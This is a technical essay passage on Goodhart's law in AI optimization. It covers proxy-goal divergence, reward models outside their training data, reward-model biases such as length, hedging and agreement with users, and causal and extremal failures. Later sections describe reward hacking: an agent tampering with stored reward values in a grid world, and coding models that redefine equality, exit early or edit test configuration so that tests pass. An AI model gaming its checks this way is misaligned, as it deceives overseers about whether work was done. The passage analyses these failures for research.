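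Selection can also produce a lower V than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues show that if the error is normal but its variance depends on V, best-of-n sampling converges on the value of V with the noisiest scores. In some simulations where they made bad options the noisiest, V ended up below the average for a random option. In one simulation where V fell, the proxy still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly, so accuracy on ordinary comparisons did not reveal the problem.

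El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which V falls without limit as the threshold rises. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of V, but its tail is slightly heavier where V is lower, and at high enough thresholds this difference outweighs everything else.

Their simulation of a recommender system shows how such dependence might arise. Users' tastes drift towards what the system shows them, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. But the setting with the highest proxy value had a goal value V of only 986, while the highest V available was 56,539.

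Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and distinguish four outcomes as the threshold on U rises:

| Outcome | Correlation of V and U above the threshold | Average V above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
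| Strong | No condition | Falls to its minimum |

In the 2024 paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" differently, to mean a negative correlation between V and U among the top scorers. With a uniformly distributed goal and power-law error, the correlation turns negative but V returns to its average of 0.5, which is above its minimum of 0. This outcome is strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by the 2025 one.

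Majka and El-Mhamdi then summarize which outcome to expect from which tails:

| Tail of V | Tail of X | If V and X are independent | If they are dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Heavy | Depends on which tail is heavier | Not studied |
| Heavy | Light | No Goodhart effect | Not studied |
| Light | Heavy | Weak, worse with heavier tails | Strong, in one example |
| Light | Light | Benign | Benign |

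The last row is too general. Exponential error is light-tailed, but when the goal is uniform, it leads to a weak outcome even under independence, because V levels off below its maximum. For dependent errors, Majka and El-Mhamdi prove the benign outcome only when V and X are jointly normal. The example with noisy mediocre options has light tails and still leads to a weak outcome.

For the jointly normal case, let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance, with a greater than b. For a high threshold m,

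E[ V | U > m ] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With c = 0, the fraction is the one in the normal shrinkage formula. The correlation above the threshold is approximately

(a + c) · √(a + b + 2c) / ( m · √(ab − c²) )

which shrinks towards zero as m grows but never changes sign. A jointly normal V and U have a straight regression line, so an extra point of U predicts the same change in V at every score. The sign of the slope is the sign of a + c, which is also the covariance of V and U across all options. If the correlation is positive to begin with, higher scores therefore go with higher V at every level. The condition that a is greater than b ensures this, because c can then never be as low as −a.

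Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a negative covariance raises the V a designer gets and a positive one lowers it, which is true for a fixed threshold. With a = 4 and b = 1, V averages about 0.8m if V and X are independent, about m if c = −1, and about 0.71m if c = 1. But a positive covariance also spreads the scores out, so more options pass the threshold. If the designer instead selects a fixed top fraction, the average V of the chosen options is highest of these three cases when c = 1 and lowest when c = −1.

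Their example of a strong outcome combines an exponential V with a power-law error X that tends to be largest when V is close to zero. Selecting for high U mostly selects for high X, and so for low V. In this example, V falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. At a threshold of 100, the average V is about 0.0001 for one version of the error and 0.00000001 for another with a much lighter tail, because a large error in the second version requires V to be even closer to zero. This reverses the usual pattern only because of how the example ties X to V.

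### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions, and used the Hill estimator, which estimates how heavy a tail is from the largest values in a sample.

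The scores looked approximately normal for the smaller model on random tokens and for Starling on the chat model's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Overall, the results were consistent with light tails.

Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also used an algorithm that searches for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary answers, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only 0.019. (The paper gives 0.0257, which is not the product of its own factors.) With the same divergence, best-of-n sampling could use about 1.7 million samples and raise normally distributed scores by about five standard deviations.

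These are measurements of U. A light-tailed U suggests that X is also light-tailed, since heavy tails in V and X would have to cancel out to produce it. But a light-tailed U does not show that X is independent of V. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

More recent measurements also show light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined reward scores for various prompts and models and found that the upper tail closely followed a normal curve, even where the rest of the distribution was skewed. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) describe some prompts as having heavy-tailed rewards, but they rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and call the tail heavy if many answers score close to 1. The two findings do not conflict, because a score with a maximum cannot be heavy-tailed in the sense that Kwa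 and colleagues use.

Newer evidence suggests that dependence is the more immediate problem. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) used six reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and answering model. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

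If both groups' scores are normal, best-of-n sampling improves at first because correct answers have the higher average. It eventually gets worse because the highest scores come from the more variable group. Yano and colleagues estimate that the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / ( 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, n* is about 260. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, it is only about 7. The formula leaves out the share of answers that are correct, so it gives only the scale at which trouble begins.

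Gui and colleagues looked for actual failures in public data, with 13 reward models, five tasks and 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. In one, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. In three others, including one with a 340-billion-parameter reward model, choosing by score was worse from the start than choosing at random, and accuracy fell by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

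In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka to argue that harmful failure under strong optimization is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. They reason that the errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome, and that nobody can predict how much optimization will cause failure. The theorems do not establish how often each kind of error occurs, and failures were uncommon in the 65 combinations. But those tests stopped at 32 answers per prompt, so they provide almost no evidence about the top thousandth of scores.

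## Extremal Goodhart: optimizing beyond the observed range

People like sugar because sweet foods were scarce and nutritious for most of human evolution. Modern diets contain far more sugar than early humans could find, and at that level, eating according to this taste worsens health. Garrabrant uses this as an example of extremal Goodhart.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways in which a proxy can fail outside the observed range. In model insufficiency, the same relation holds everywhere, but the designer has fitted a simplified version of it that is accurate only in the observed range. In regime change, the relation changes beyond some boundary, so even a perfect description of the observed range is wrong outside it.

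### Model insufficiency: a line fitted to a curve

Suppose the quality of an answer, V, depends on the number of examples it contains, z, so that V = z − 0.05z². The first few examples help a lot, but later ones make the answer tedious. Quality peaks at 5 when z = 10 and falls back to 0 at z = 20.

A developer has seen only answers with between 0 and 2 examples. (To keep the arithmetic simple, let z take any value in that range with equal probability.) The best-fitting straight line is U = 0.9z + 0.03. In the observed range, it is never off by more than about 0.03, and its correlation with V is 0.9996. Further out, it compares with V as follows:

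| Examples | Proxy U | Goal V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 4.53 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 9.03 | 5.00 |
| 15 | 13.53 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 18.03 | 0 |

Optimizing the proxy is useful at first, even well outside the observed range. Past 10 examples, each further example raises U and lowers V.

The curve is the same everywhere, so the developer could in principle have found it from the observed answers. But if quality ratings have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the developer would need about 4,500 of them before the estimated curvature was twice its standard error. A handful would be enough if they covered the range from 0 to 20.

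A more flexible model does not solve the problem by itself. If a developer fits a curve with a squared term to 500 ratings from the observed range, the prediction for z = 20 has a standard error of about 27. This avoids the false precision of the simpler model, but the prediction is too uncertain to be useful.

### Regime change: a boundary outside the data

Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model of regime change has V = U + x up to some boundary and V = U + y beyond it. For example, let V equal U up to 50 and U − 10 above that. V drops by 10 at the boundary, and U has to reach 60 before V is back at 50. No amount of data from below 50 would reveal the drop. Their physical examples include a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, and the relation between height and wind speed, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

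A boundary can also come from a limit on what is possible, as when the proxy and the goal compete for the same resource. In Garrabrant's mathematical example, U and V each have a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.8, but only combinations within a disc of radius 5 (U² + V² ≤ 25) can occur.

For ordinary values of U, the average V is 0.8U, as it would be without the limit. The line V = 0.8U meets the edge of the disc at U = 3.9, and the values of V it predicts beyond that point are impossible.

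| Proxy U | Prediction 0.8U | Average V | Highest possible V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 4.58 |
| 3.0 | 2.40 | 2.39 | 4.00 |
| 3.7 | 2.96 | 2.71 | 3.36 |
| 4.0 | 3.20 | 2.59 | 3.00 |
| 4.5 | 3.60 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| 5.0 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |

The average peaks slightly before the line meets the edge, at about U = 3.7, because the limit already rules out the highest values of V there.

Only about one case in 20,000 has a U above 3.7, and the limit leaves the overall correlation at 0.80. A designer who checks a few thousand cases would see a reliable proxy. Picking the option with the highest U from a random sample is also fairly safe, since it would take more than 100 million draws to expect a U of 4.5. But a designer who can construct options directly could build one with a U of 5 and get a V of 0.

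### How a good correlation can hide bad outputs

A correlation is an average over all cases, so rare cases have little influence on it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives the example of a language model that can produce only three outputs. The goal V is the probability that an output is acceptable. The proxy U gives 60 percent of its weight to V and 40 percent to a spurious feature that the reward model has learned to score highly.

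| Output | Starting probability | Goal V | Spurious feature | Proxy U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Output C has the highest proxy score and the lowest value, but it is so rare that the correlation between U and V is still 0.88. The proxy correctly ranks 92 percent of pairs of different outputs drawn from the starting policy.

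Now suppose that a developer trains the policy on U with a KL penalty of strength β, and that training reaches the exact optimum. Direct calculation gives these results, with optimization getting stronger as β falls:

| β | Probability of C | Average U | Average V | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 80% |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 | 20% |
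| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | under 1% |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | under 1% |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 | under 1% |

At first, training mostly replaces B with A, which is an improvement. Once B is nearly gone, the only way to raise the proxy is to replace A with C. V falls below its starting value when β is about 0.008. From its peak, V loses 0.46 while U gains 0.02.

The last column shows the proxy's accuracy on pairs of different outputs from the trained policy. This accuracy drops from 92 to 20 percent by the time V peaks, although the proxy has not changed. Training removes the bad outputs that the proxy correctly scores as bad, and the proxy misranks most of the pairs that remain.

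Best-of-n sampling has the same problem. The average V is highest, at 0.84, when the developer draws four outputs. With 100 draws, C is usually among them, and the average falls to 0.47.

### Reward models outside their training data

As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score outputs that its training data may not cover. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the resulting difference in how well the reward model predicts preferences.

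Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that more data of the same kind can't close this gap. If the network cannot represent human preferences exactly, its best fit is most accurate where the data are dense. So even with unlimited labels, the best fit for the starting policy's outputs is generally not the best fit for a later policy's outputs. A neural network can therefore have the same model insufficiency as the straight line.

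In one illustrative task, each output is a point on a plane. The true reward rises and falls in waves across the plane, and the reward model is a tiny network with four hidden units. The network ranked pairs of outputs well near the center, where the starting policy's outputs lay. As the policy moved away from the center, the network's accuracy fell, and the true reward improved and then got worse. The researchers then refitted the network to the same labels, giving more weight to outputs that the current policy was likely to produce. The accuracy recovered, so the data already contained the information that the network had failed to capture.

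The evidence from the language model experiments is less clear. In one summarization experiment, standard training produced summaries that beat the reference 59.6 percent of the time, as judged by a gold reward model. One round of refitting raised this to 68.6 percent. But the method also measures the KL penalty from a more recent policy, and that change alone gave 67.5 percent.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measures the accuracy gap directly. It trains five reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and uses a stronger reward model as the gold standard. The training pairs come from the public dataset UltraFeedback, the policy itself, or a mixture of the two. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs that a reward model and the gold standard rank the same way.

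| Training prompts with the policy's own outputs | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on dataset outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

A developer who trained and tested only on the dataset would see 76.2 percent accuracy, but accuracy on the policy's outputs was 58.7 percent, not far above chance. The model trained entirely on the policy's outputs reached 66.0 percent on them, so unfamiliarity accounts for roughly 7 points of the 17.5-point drop. The rest seems to arise because these pairs are harder to rank.

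These figures are for the policy before reinforcement learning, which can move the outputs much further. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal reasoning model during training. Its answers became 87 words longer on average, and many reached the length limit. Citations and legal jargon, which had been almost absent, became common in some answers. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. In other experiments, the true reward rises before it falls. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), it peaked at 31.2 percent, while the proxy kept rising to 72 percent.

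Accuracy on a fixed test set may therefore be a poor guide to which reward model will train the best policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested this on creative writing, using language models that judge which of two stories is better. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on pairs of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge.

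Judge training raised the accuracy of one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge on the human-written pairs from 60.0 to 83.2 percent. The policy that learned from the trained judge reached a gold rating of 803 but then fell to 501, by which point a policy that learned from the untrained judge was at 542. The gold judge is itself a verdict-only model, which may favor judges of the same type, and a smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The study also did not measure the judges' accuracy on the policies' own stories, so it does not show exactly why accuracy on the fixed test failed to predict the result.

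A reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar data also depends on how that data differs from what it was trained on. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares explicit reward models, which have a separate output for the score, with implicit ones, which calculate the score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the answer. In one comparison, both types were about 97 percent accurate on familiar data. When the wording of the answers changed, the explicit model was 99 percent accurate and the implicit one 52 percent, which is close to chance. When the subject matter changed, the implicit models did at least as well as the explicit ones.

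Some reward models remain accurate during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a judge with about 26 billion parameters to estimate the probability that a much smaller policy had solved a mathematics problem. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 answers from other models, then checked its estimates against the answer key on 25,600 of the policy's answers, collected over 100 training steps. The average gap between the estimated probability and the actual success rate was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a standard judge built on the same language model. They saw no sign that the policy was exploiting the judge, and the policy improved as much as one trained on the answer key.

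The judge was less accurate when the policy trained only on problems it had mostly failed before. The judge's average estimate was 28 percent, but only 17 percent of the answers were correct. The policy still improved, though slightly less than with the answer key. A hundred steps is fairly mild optimization, so the result does not show how accurate the judge would be under much longer training.

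### What optimization adds to distribution shift

Machine learning systems often fail when the data change, even if nobody is optimizing against them. A model trained on summer photographs may make errors on winter ones. Manheim and Garrabrant describe out-of-sample prediction in statistics as a form of extremal Goodhart. Optimization makes the problem worse because it influences which unfamiliar cases the model receives.

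As with unequal noise in regressional Goodhart, most of the highest scores are the noisiest ones. Here, the noise is largest where the designer has the least data. Suppose that 1,010 outputs are equally good and 10 of them are unfamiliar. The errors in all the scores are unbiased and normally distributed, but their standard deviation is ten times as large for the unfamiliar outputs. An output picked at random has about a 1 percent chance of being unfamiliar, while the one with the highest score has about a 99 percent chance.

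Optimization also keeps pushing in the same direction. A change of season alters photographs by a limited amount, in a direction unrelated to the model's mistakes. A policy that scores higher for longer answers will keep lengthening them until something stops it, such as a KL penalty or a length limit.

Demski and Garrabrant doubt that better judgment alone would solve extremal Goodhart. In principle, a designer could assign probabilities to everything that might go wrong outside the observed range and choose the option with the best expected value, but a strong optimizer would then search for proposals that look good according to those probabilities, including any mistakes in them. They think human judgment would also be unreliable under such conditions, so a system that had learned to judge exactly as a person does would still have the problem.

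They add that the failure can come suddenly and with little warning. In Gans's example, a developer who gradually reduced β from 0.1 to 0.035 would see both the proxy and the goal improve at every step. Meanwhile, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own outputs would fall from 80 to 20 percent, so a developer who labeled fresh pairs from the current policy could notice the problem before V began to fall.

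## Causal Goodhart: intervening on correlates of the goal

Causal Goodhart is the failure in which an intervention raises the proxy by a route that does not raise the goal. For example, long answers to a question are often better than short ones because a writer with more to say needs more words, so someone choosing between finished answers might reasonably pick a long one. But a writer who has to produce at least 800 words can do it by padding, and then the length is no sign of quality. This can happen at ordinary values of the proxy, even if 800-word answers are common and most of them are good.

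### Causal graphs and the do-notation

A causal graph shows which variables directly affect which others, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An equation for each variable then gives its value in terms of its direct causes, usually with some random noise. For example, let an answer's informativeness I affect both its length L and its quality Q:

L ← I → Q

Suppose an answer's length L is the proxy U and its quality Q is the goal V. Let L = I + noise and Q = I + noise, where I and the two noise terms are independent and standard normal. The correlation between length and quality is then 0.5. Average length is zero, so a length of 3 means a long answer.

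If a designer picks answers whose length is 3, the shrinkage formula with equal variances attributes half of that length to informativeness. The noise in quality is unrelated to length, so

E[ Q | L = 3 ] = 1.5

Forcing the length to be 3 is different because it is an intervention. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an intervention on a variable replaces that variable's equation and leaves all the others unchanged. On the graph, it breaks the arrows that point into the variable. In the entry's gas grill example, someone who sets the flame by pouring in kerosene and lighting it affects how well the meat cooks but not the gas level.

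The notation do(L = 3) means that someone has set L to 3 in this way. The equation L = I + noise no longer applies, so the length carries no information about I, which still averages zero:

E[ Q | do(L = 3) ] = 0

By contrast, do(I = 3) raises both length and quality to 3 on average.

A designer who has only data on length and quality cannot tell which result to expect. Suppose readers like long answers, so that length directly affects quality. Let L have variance 2, and let Q = L/2 + noise, with a noise variance of 1.5. Length and quality then have the same joint distribution as before, and answers of length 3 again have an expected quality of 1.5. But now forcing the length to 3 also gives an expected quality of 1.5. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) states the general rule that no amount of observational data can determine the effects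 of interventions without further assumptions about the causal structure.

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases by where the designer intervenes. In the table, each arrow adds independent standard normal noise, and the designer sets one variable to 3.

| Case | Graph | Variable set to 3 | Average proxy U | Average goal V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | V ← X → U | X | 3 | 3 |
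| Intermediary | V → X → U | X | 3 | 0 |
| Metric manipulation | V → U, or V ← X → U | U | 3 | 0 |

In their example of a shared cause, a teacher's pupils take two tests with correlated scores. If the teacher trains general test-taking skills, the pupils will differ less in those skills, and the scores on the two tests will probably correlate less. Similarly, if every answer has an informativeness of 3, length and quality no longer correlate, and picking the longest answer doesn't improve quality.

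This case fits oddly with the other two because the intervention raises the goal as much as the proxy. It is a Goodhart effect under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, which requires only that the statistical relationship collapse. They accept that the outcome may be no worse than without optimization. However, the designer loses a measure that was useful for further selection.

A school that gives its pupils the exam answers in advance intervenes on an intermediary. Pupils' understanding normally determines what they write, which determines their marks. The school changes what they write without changing their understanding. In metric manipulation, the teacher alters the marks directly.

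A designer can cause such a failure even when their beliefs about the current situation are correct. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the planner builds enough of them in one area, they will slow the wind there and make the model inaccurate.

Conversely, a designer can be wrong about the causal structure and never commit causal Goodhart, as long as the designer only selects. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the mistake then produces a regressional or extremal failure:

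- If there is an unnoticed intermediary between goal and proxy, it adds noise. A designer who believes that V affects U directly, with one unit of noise, expects an option with U = 3 to have a V of 1.5. With an intermediary that adds a second unit, the true average is 1.
- If goal and proxy have an unnoticed shared cause, the proxy works until selection happens to hold that cause fixed. Among equally informative answers, for example, length is useless. This resembles a change of regime.
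- If the proxy has an unnoticed additional cause, the result depends on how that cause behaves. When it looks like ordinary noise, it makes regressional Goodhart worse. When its effect is nonlinear, the failure is extremal.

### Garrabrant's test applied to language models

A failure is causal, by Garrabrant's test, if it goes away when the designer samples high-proxy cases instead of producing them. In the length example, sampling cases with a length of 3 gives an average quality of 1.5, while forcing the length to 3 gives 0, so the loss of 1.5 is causal. The remaining gap between a length of 3 and a quality of 1.5 is regressional. Garrabrant also says that causal failures cannot occur when someone chooses between algorithms by their performance on test inputs, because the choice does not affect how well any of them works.

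Best-of-n sampling is a choice of this kind. If the reward model scored answers only by length, a developer who sampled about 36 answers and kept the longest would get an average length of 3 and an average quality of 1.5.

In theory, reinforcement learning can act as a form of selection rather than an intervention like do(L = 3), even though it changes how answers arise. At the exact optimum under a KL penalty, the policy only reweights answers that the starting policy could already give.

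Suppose length is the reward and β is 2/3. Informativeness and padding (the noise in length) each rise to an average of 1.5. The average length is then 3 and the average quality 1.5, as under selection. The KL divergence is 2.25. A policy that reached the same average length by padding alone would have a divergence of 4.5 and an average quality of 0, so the penalty favors the policy that also raises informativeness.

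Real training only approximates this optimum. It adjusts weights that the model uses for every prompt, and some ways of raising the score are easier to learn than others. A model can learn to restate the question and add a summary on any topic, but being more informative requires facts it may not have. If the model learns to pad first, the average quality for a given length will be closer to 0 than to 1.5. The same flaw in a reward model may do little harm under best-of-n sampling and much more under reinforcement learning.

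### What reward models respond to

A feature such as length can cause this kind of failure if changing it raises the reward model's score without improving the answer. Fokoué draws a graph in which the response affects surface features (length, bullet points, a confident tone), which in turn affect the score. People's true preference is connected to the score only through an unobserved variable. Taken literally, the graph implies that changing the response can't make people like it more, because no path leads from the response to the true preference. The graph therefore shows how a policy can exploit the score through surface features, but omits how it could raise the score by giving better answers.

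A feature of an answer can correlate with a reward model's score without affecting it. For example, long answers may score higher because they contain more information. Researchers therefore try to change only one feature of an answer and compare the scores before and after. They usually have a language model rewrite the answer, but it tends to change other features as well.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem by rewriting each text twice. The paper demonstrates the method on a feature that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. The researchers added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that the opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points.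 But when GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions are free of typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero.

The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same sorts of unwanted changes in both directions, and that the effect of these changes on the score does not depend on the feature under study. In tests on several leading reward models, it estimated a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. One reward model built to correct another's length bias also turned out to have improved less than it had seemed to.

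*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to test four reward models and three chat models acting as judges. The rewrites made answers longer, more structured, vaguer, more flattering or heavier in jargon, and people judged the same pairs. The models preferred the more structured version in 89.5 percent of pairs and the longer one in 60.1 percent. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of human judges 39.4 percent of the time.

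A reward model's strong preference for a feature is not necessarily an error. The reward models disagreed with people least often about structure, in roughly 15 percent of pairs, because people liked lists too. They disagreed about jargon and vagueness in more than half of the pairs. On average, the added features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. People chose the flattering answer about half the time and the reward models chose it at a similar rate, while the chat models chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

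Some of these preferences may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two answers used a list format, the labelers had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 percent. A reward model trained on such data has a reason to treat jargon as a sign of quality, even though people liked it less when the researchers added it on its own. (Training on rewritten pairs can reduce this reliance.)

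In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent, with matched answers to questions with known solutions. To test for length bias, they compared a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a short correct answer and a long one, which averaged 171 and 477 words. The older model, based on DeBERTa, favored the long version. Several of the newer models were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

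Correlation and causal effect can differ widely, as they do for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models. Its scores on a varied benchmark correlated positively with length (+0.27), but Fein and colleagues count it among the models that penalize verbosity when correctness stays the same. The two measurements come from different kinds of prompts, which may account for part of the contrast. Still, a developer who saw only the correlation might try to make the model penalize verbosity more, when it already does so too much.

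All five models also penalized hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. When both answers were wrong, they favored the one stated without doubt.

The researchers measured agreement with the user by taking questions that a reward model had answered correctly and adding an answer suggested by the user to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model then favored the suggested answer.

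| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The DeBERTa model followed the user about equally often whether the user was right or wrong. The other models distinguished between the two cases, but even the best of them gave up a correct answer about a quarter of the time. In some of these cases, the model may have barely got the answer right, so any change to the prompt might have reversed it.

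These measurements show what the reward models respond to, but the harm depends on how a developer uses the models. The reliance on length mattered little when Fein and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling, with each of the five models choosing among 64 answers to each mathematics problem. Removing most of the link between length and score raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

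In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters against Skywork-Llama-8B. To control the length of answers, they subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token (a word or piece of a word). The answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, which suggests that the model had not lost its knowledge. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

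The measurements by Fein and colleagues suggest an explanation. Hedging takes up words and lowers the score, so a model under pressure to be brief gains twice by leaving it out. Short answers may be better on average in some collection of existing answers, but forcing a model to be brief doesn't necessarily make its answers better. The two experiments used different tasks and changed the reward in different ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much worse reinforcement learning is than selection when the reward has the same flaw.

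### Reward tampering

A system that acts in the world may be able to change the reward signal itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a small grid world called Rocks and Diamonds. An agent moves around the grid and pushes objects into a goal area. Its designer wants diamonds there and no rocks, so the intended reward at each step is

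V = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area)

The reward that the agent actually receives depends on two numbers, d and r, stored on tiles in the same grid:

U = d · (diamonds in the goal area) + r · (rocks in the goal area)

At the start, these numbers wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits a tile that represents the user, the numbers change to their intended values, d = 1 and r = −1. But the agent can also step on the tiles that store the numbers, and each step switches that tile's number between −1 and +1.

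An agent that maximizes U will set both numbers to +1 and then collect rocks as well as diamonds. If it delivers one of each, U is 2 and V is 0. An agent that visited the user and delivered only the diamond would score 1 on both U and V.

The agent's actions can affect its reward by two causal routes. One goes through the objects in the goal area, which the designer cares about, and the other through the stored numbers, which the designer uses only for measurement. Tampering uses the second route, so it is a case of metric manipulation. Everitt and colleagues also describe tampering with the reward function's input, where the agent interferes with the information the function receives about the world. For example, a cleaning robot might point its camera at a clean patch of floor.

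An agent can also get undeserved reward without tampering. If the designer had forgotten to subtract points for rocks, an agent that delivered rocks along with the diamonds would be exploiting a badly chosen reward function without changing it. The distinction depends on which parts of the environment the designer regards as the reward process, since the two number tiles in Rocks and Diamonds are otherwise just places on the grid. If the graph has no route from actions to rewards, tampering is ruled out, but an open route shows only that tampering might benefit the agent.

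In Manheim and Garrabrant's version of metric manipulation, the designer intervenes. Here the agent intervenes, but its only aim is the reward that the designer gave it. If it had a goal of its own, the failure would be adversarial.

### AI examples in 2017 and now

In 2017, Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart. He thought that most AI systems did not act in environments where it could be a problem, and that the rest could easily avoid it. Even his human examples were a little forced, such as eating caviar to become rich, or avoiding doctors because people who hear no bad news about their health tend to be healthy.

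*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of asking a language model to add unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code works. Code with many tests is often good, because programmers who write tests tend to be careful. But a model can write tests that pass without doing any of the careful work. The paper calls tests a symptom of good code, not a cause. This is too strong in general, since a test that can fail may reveal a mistake, but it holds for tests that would pass whatever the code did.

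A clearer case is a model that interferes with the tests that determine its reward. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trains coding models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and rewards them for the fraction of tests their programs pass. The testing software has three known weaknesses. A program can redefine equality so that its output counts as equal to the expected one, exit before a test fails, or use a configuration file to change how the tests run. Each raises the reward without solving the problem. A second evaluator checks the programs separately, so the researchers can compare the proxy with the goal.

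Whether such an exploit passes Garrabrant's test depends on how often a model solves the problem honestly. Suppose the model solves an easy problem honestly in 20 percent of attempts and exploits the tests in 1 percent. A developer who picked a passing program at random would get an honest solution 95 percent of the time, while a developer whose training made the exploit a habit might get none. This failure is causal because it disappears when the developer only samples. On a hard problem, the model might succeed honestly in only 0.1 percent of attempts and still use the exploit in 1 percent. About 91 percent of passing programs would then be exploits even if the developer only sampled.

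## Adversarial Goodhart: other agents that exploit the proxy

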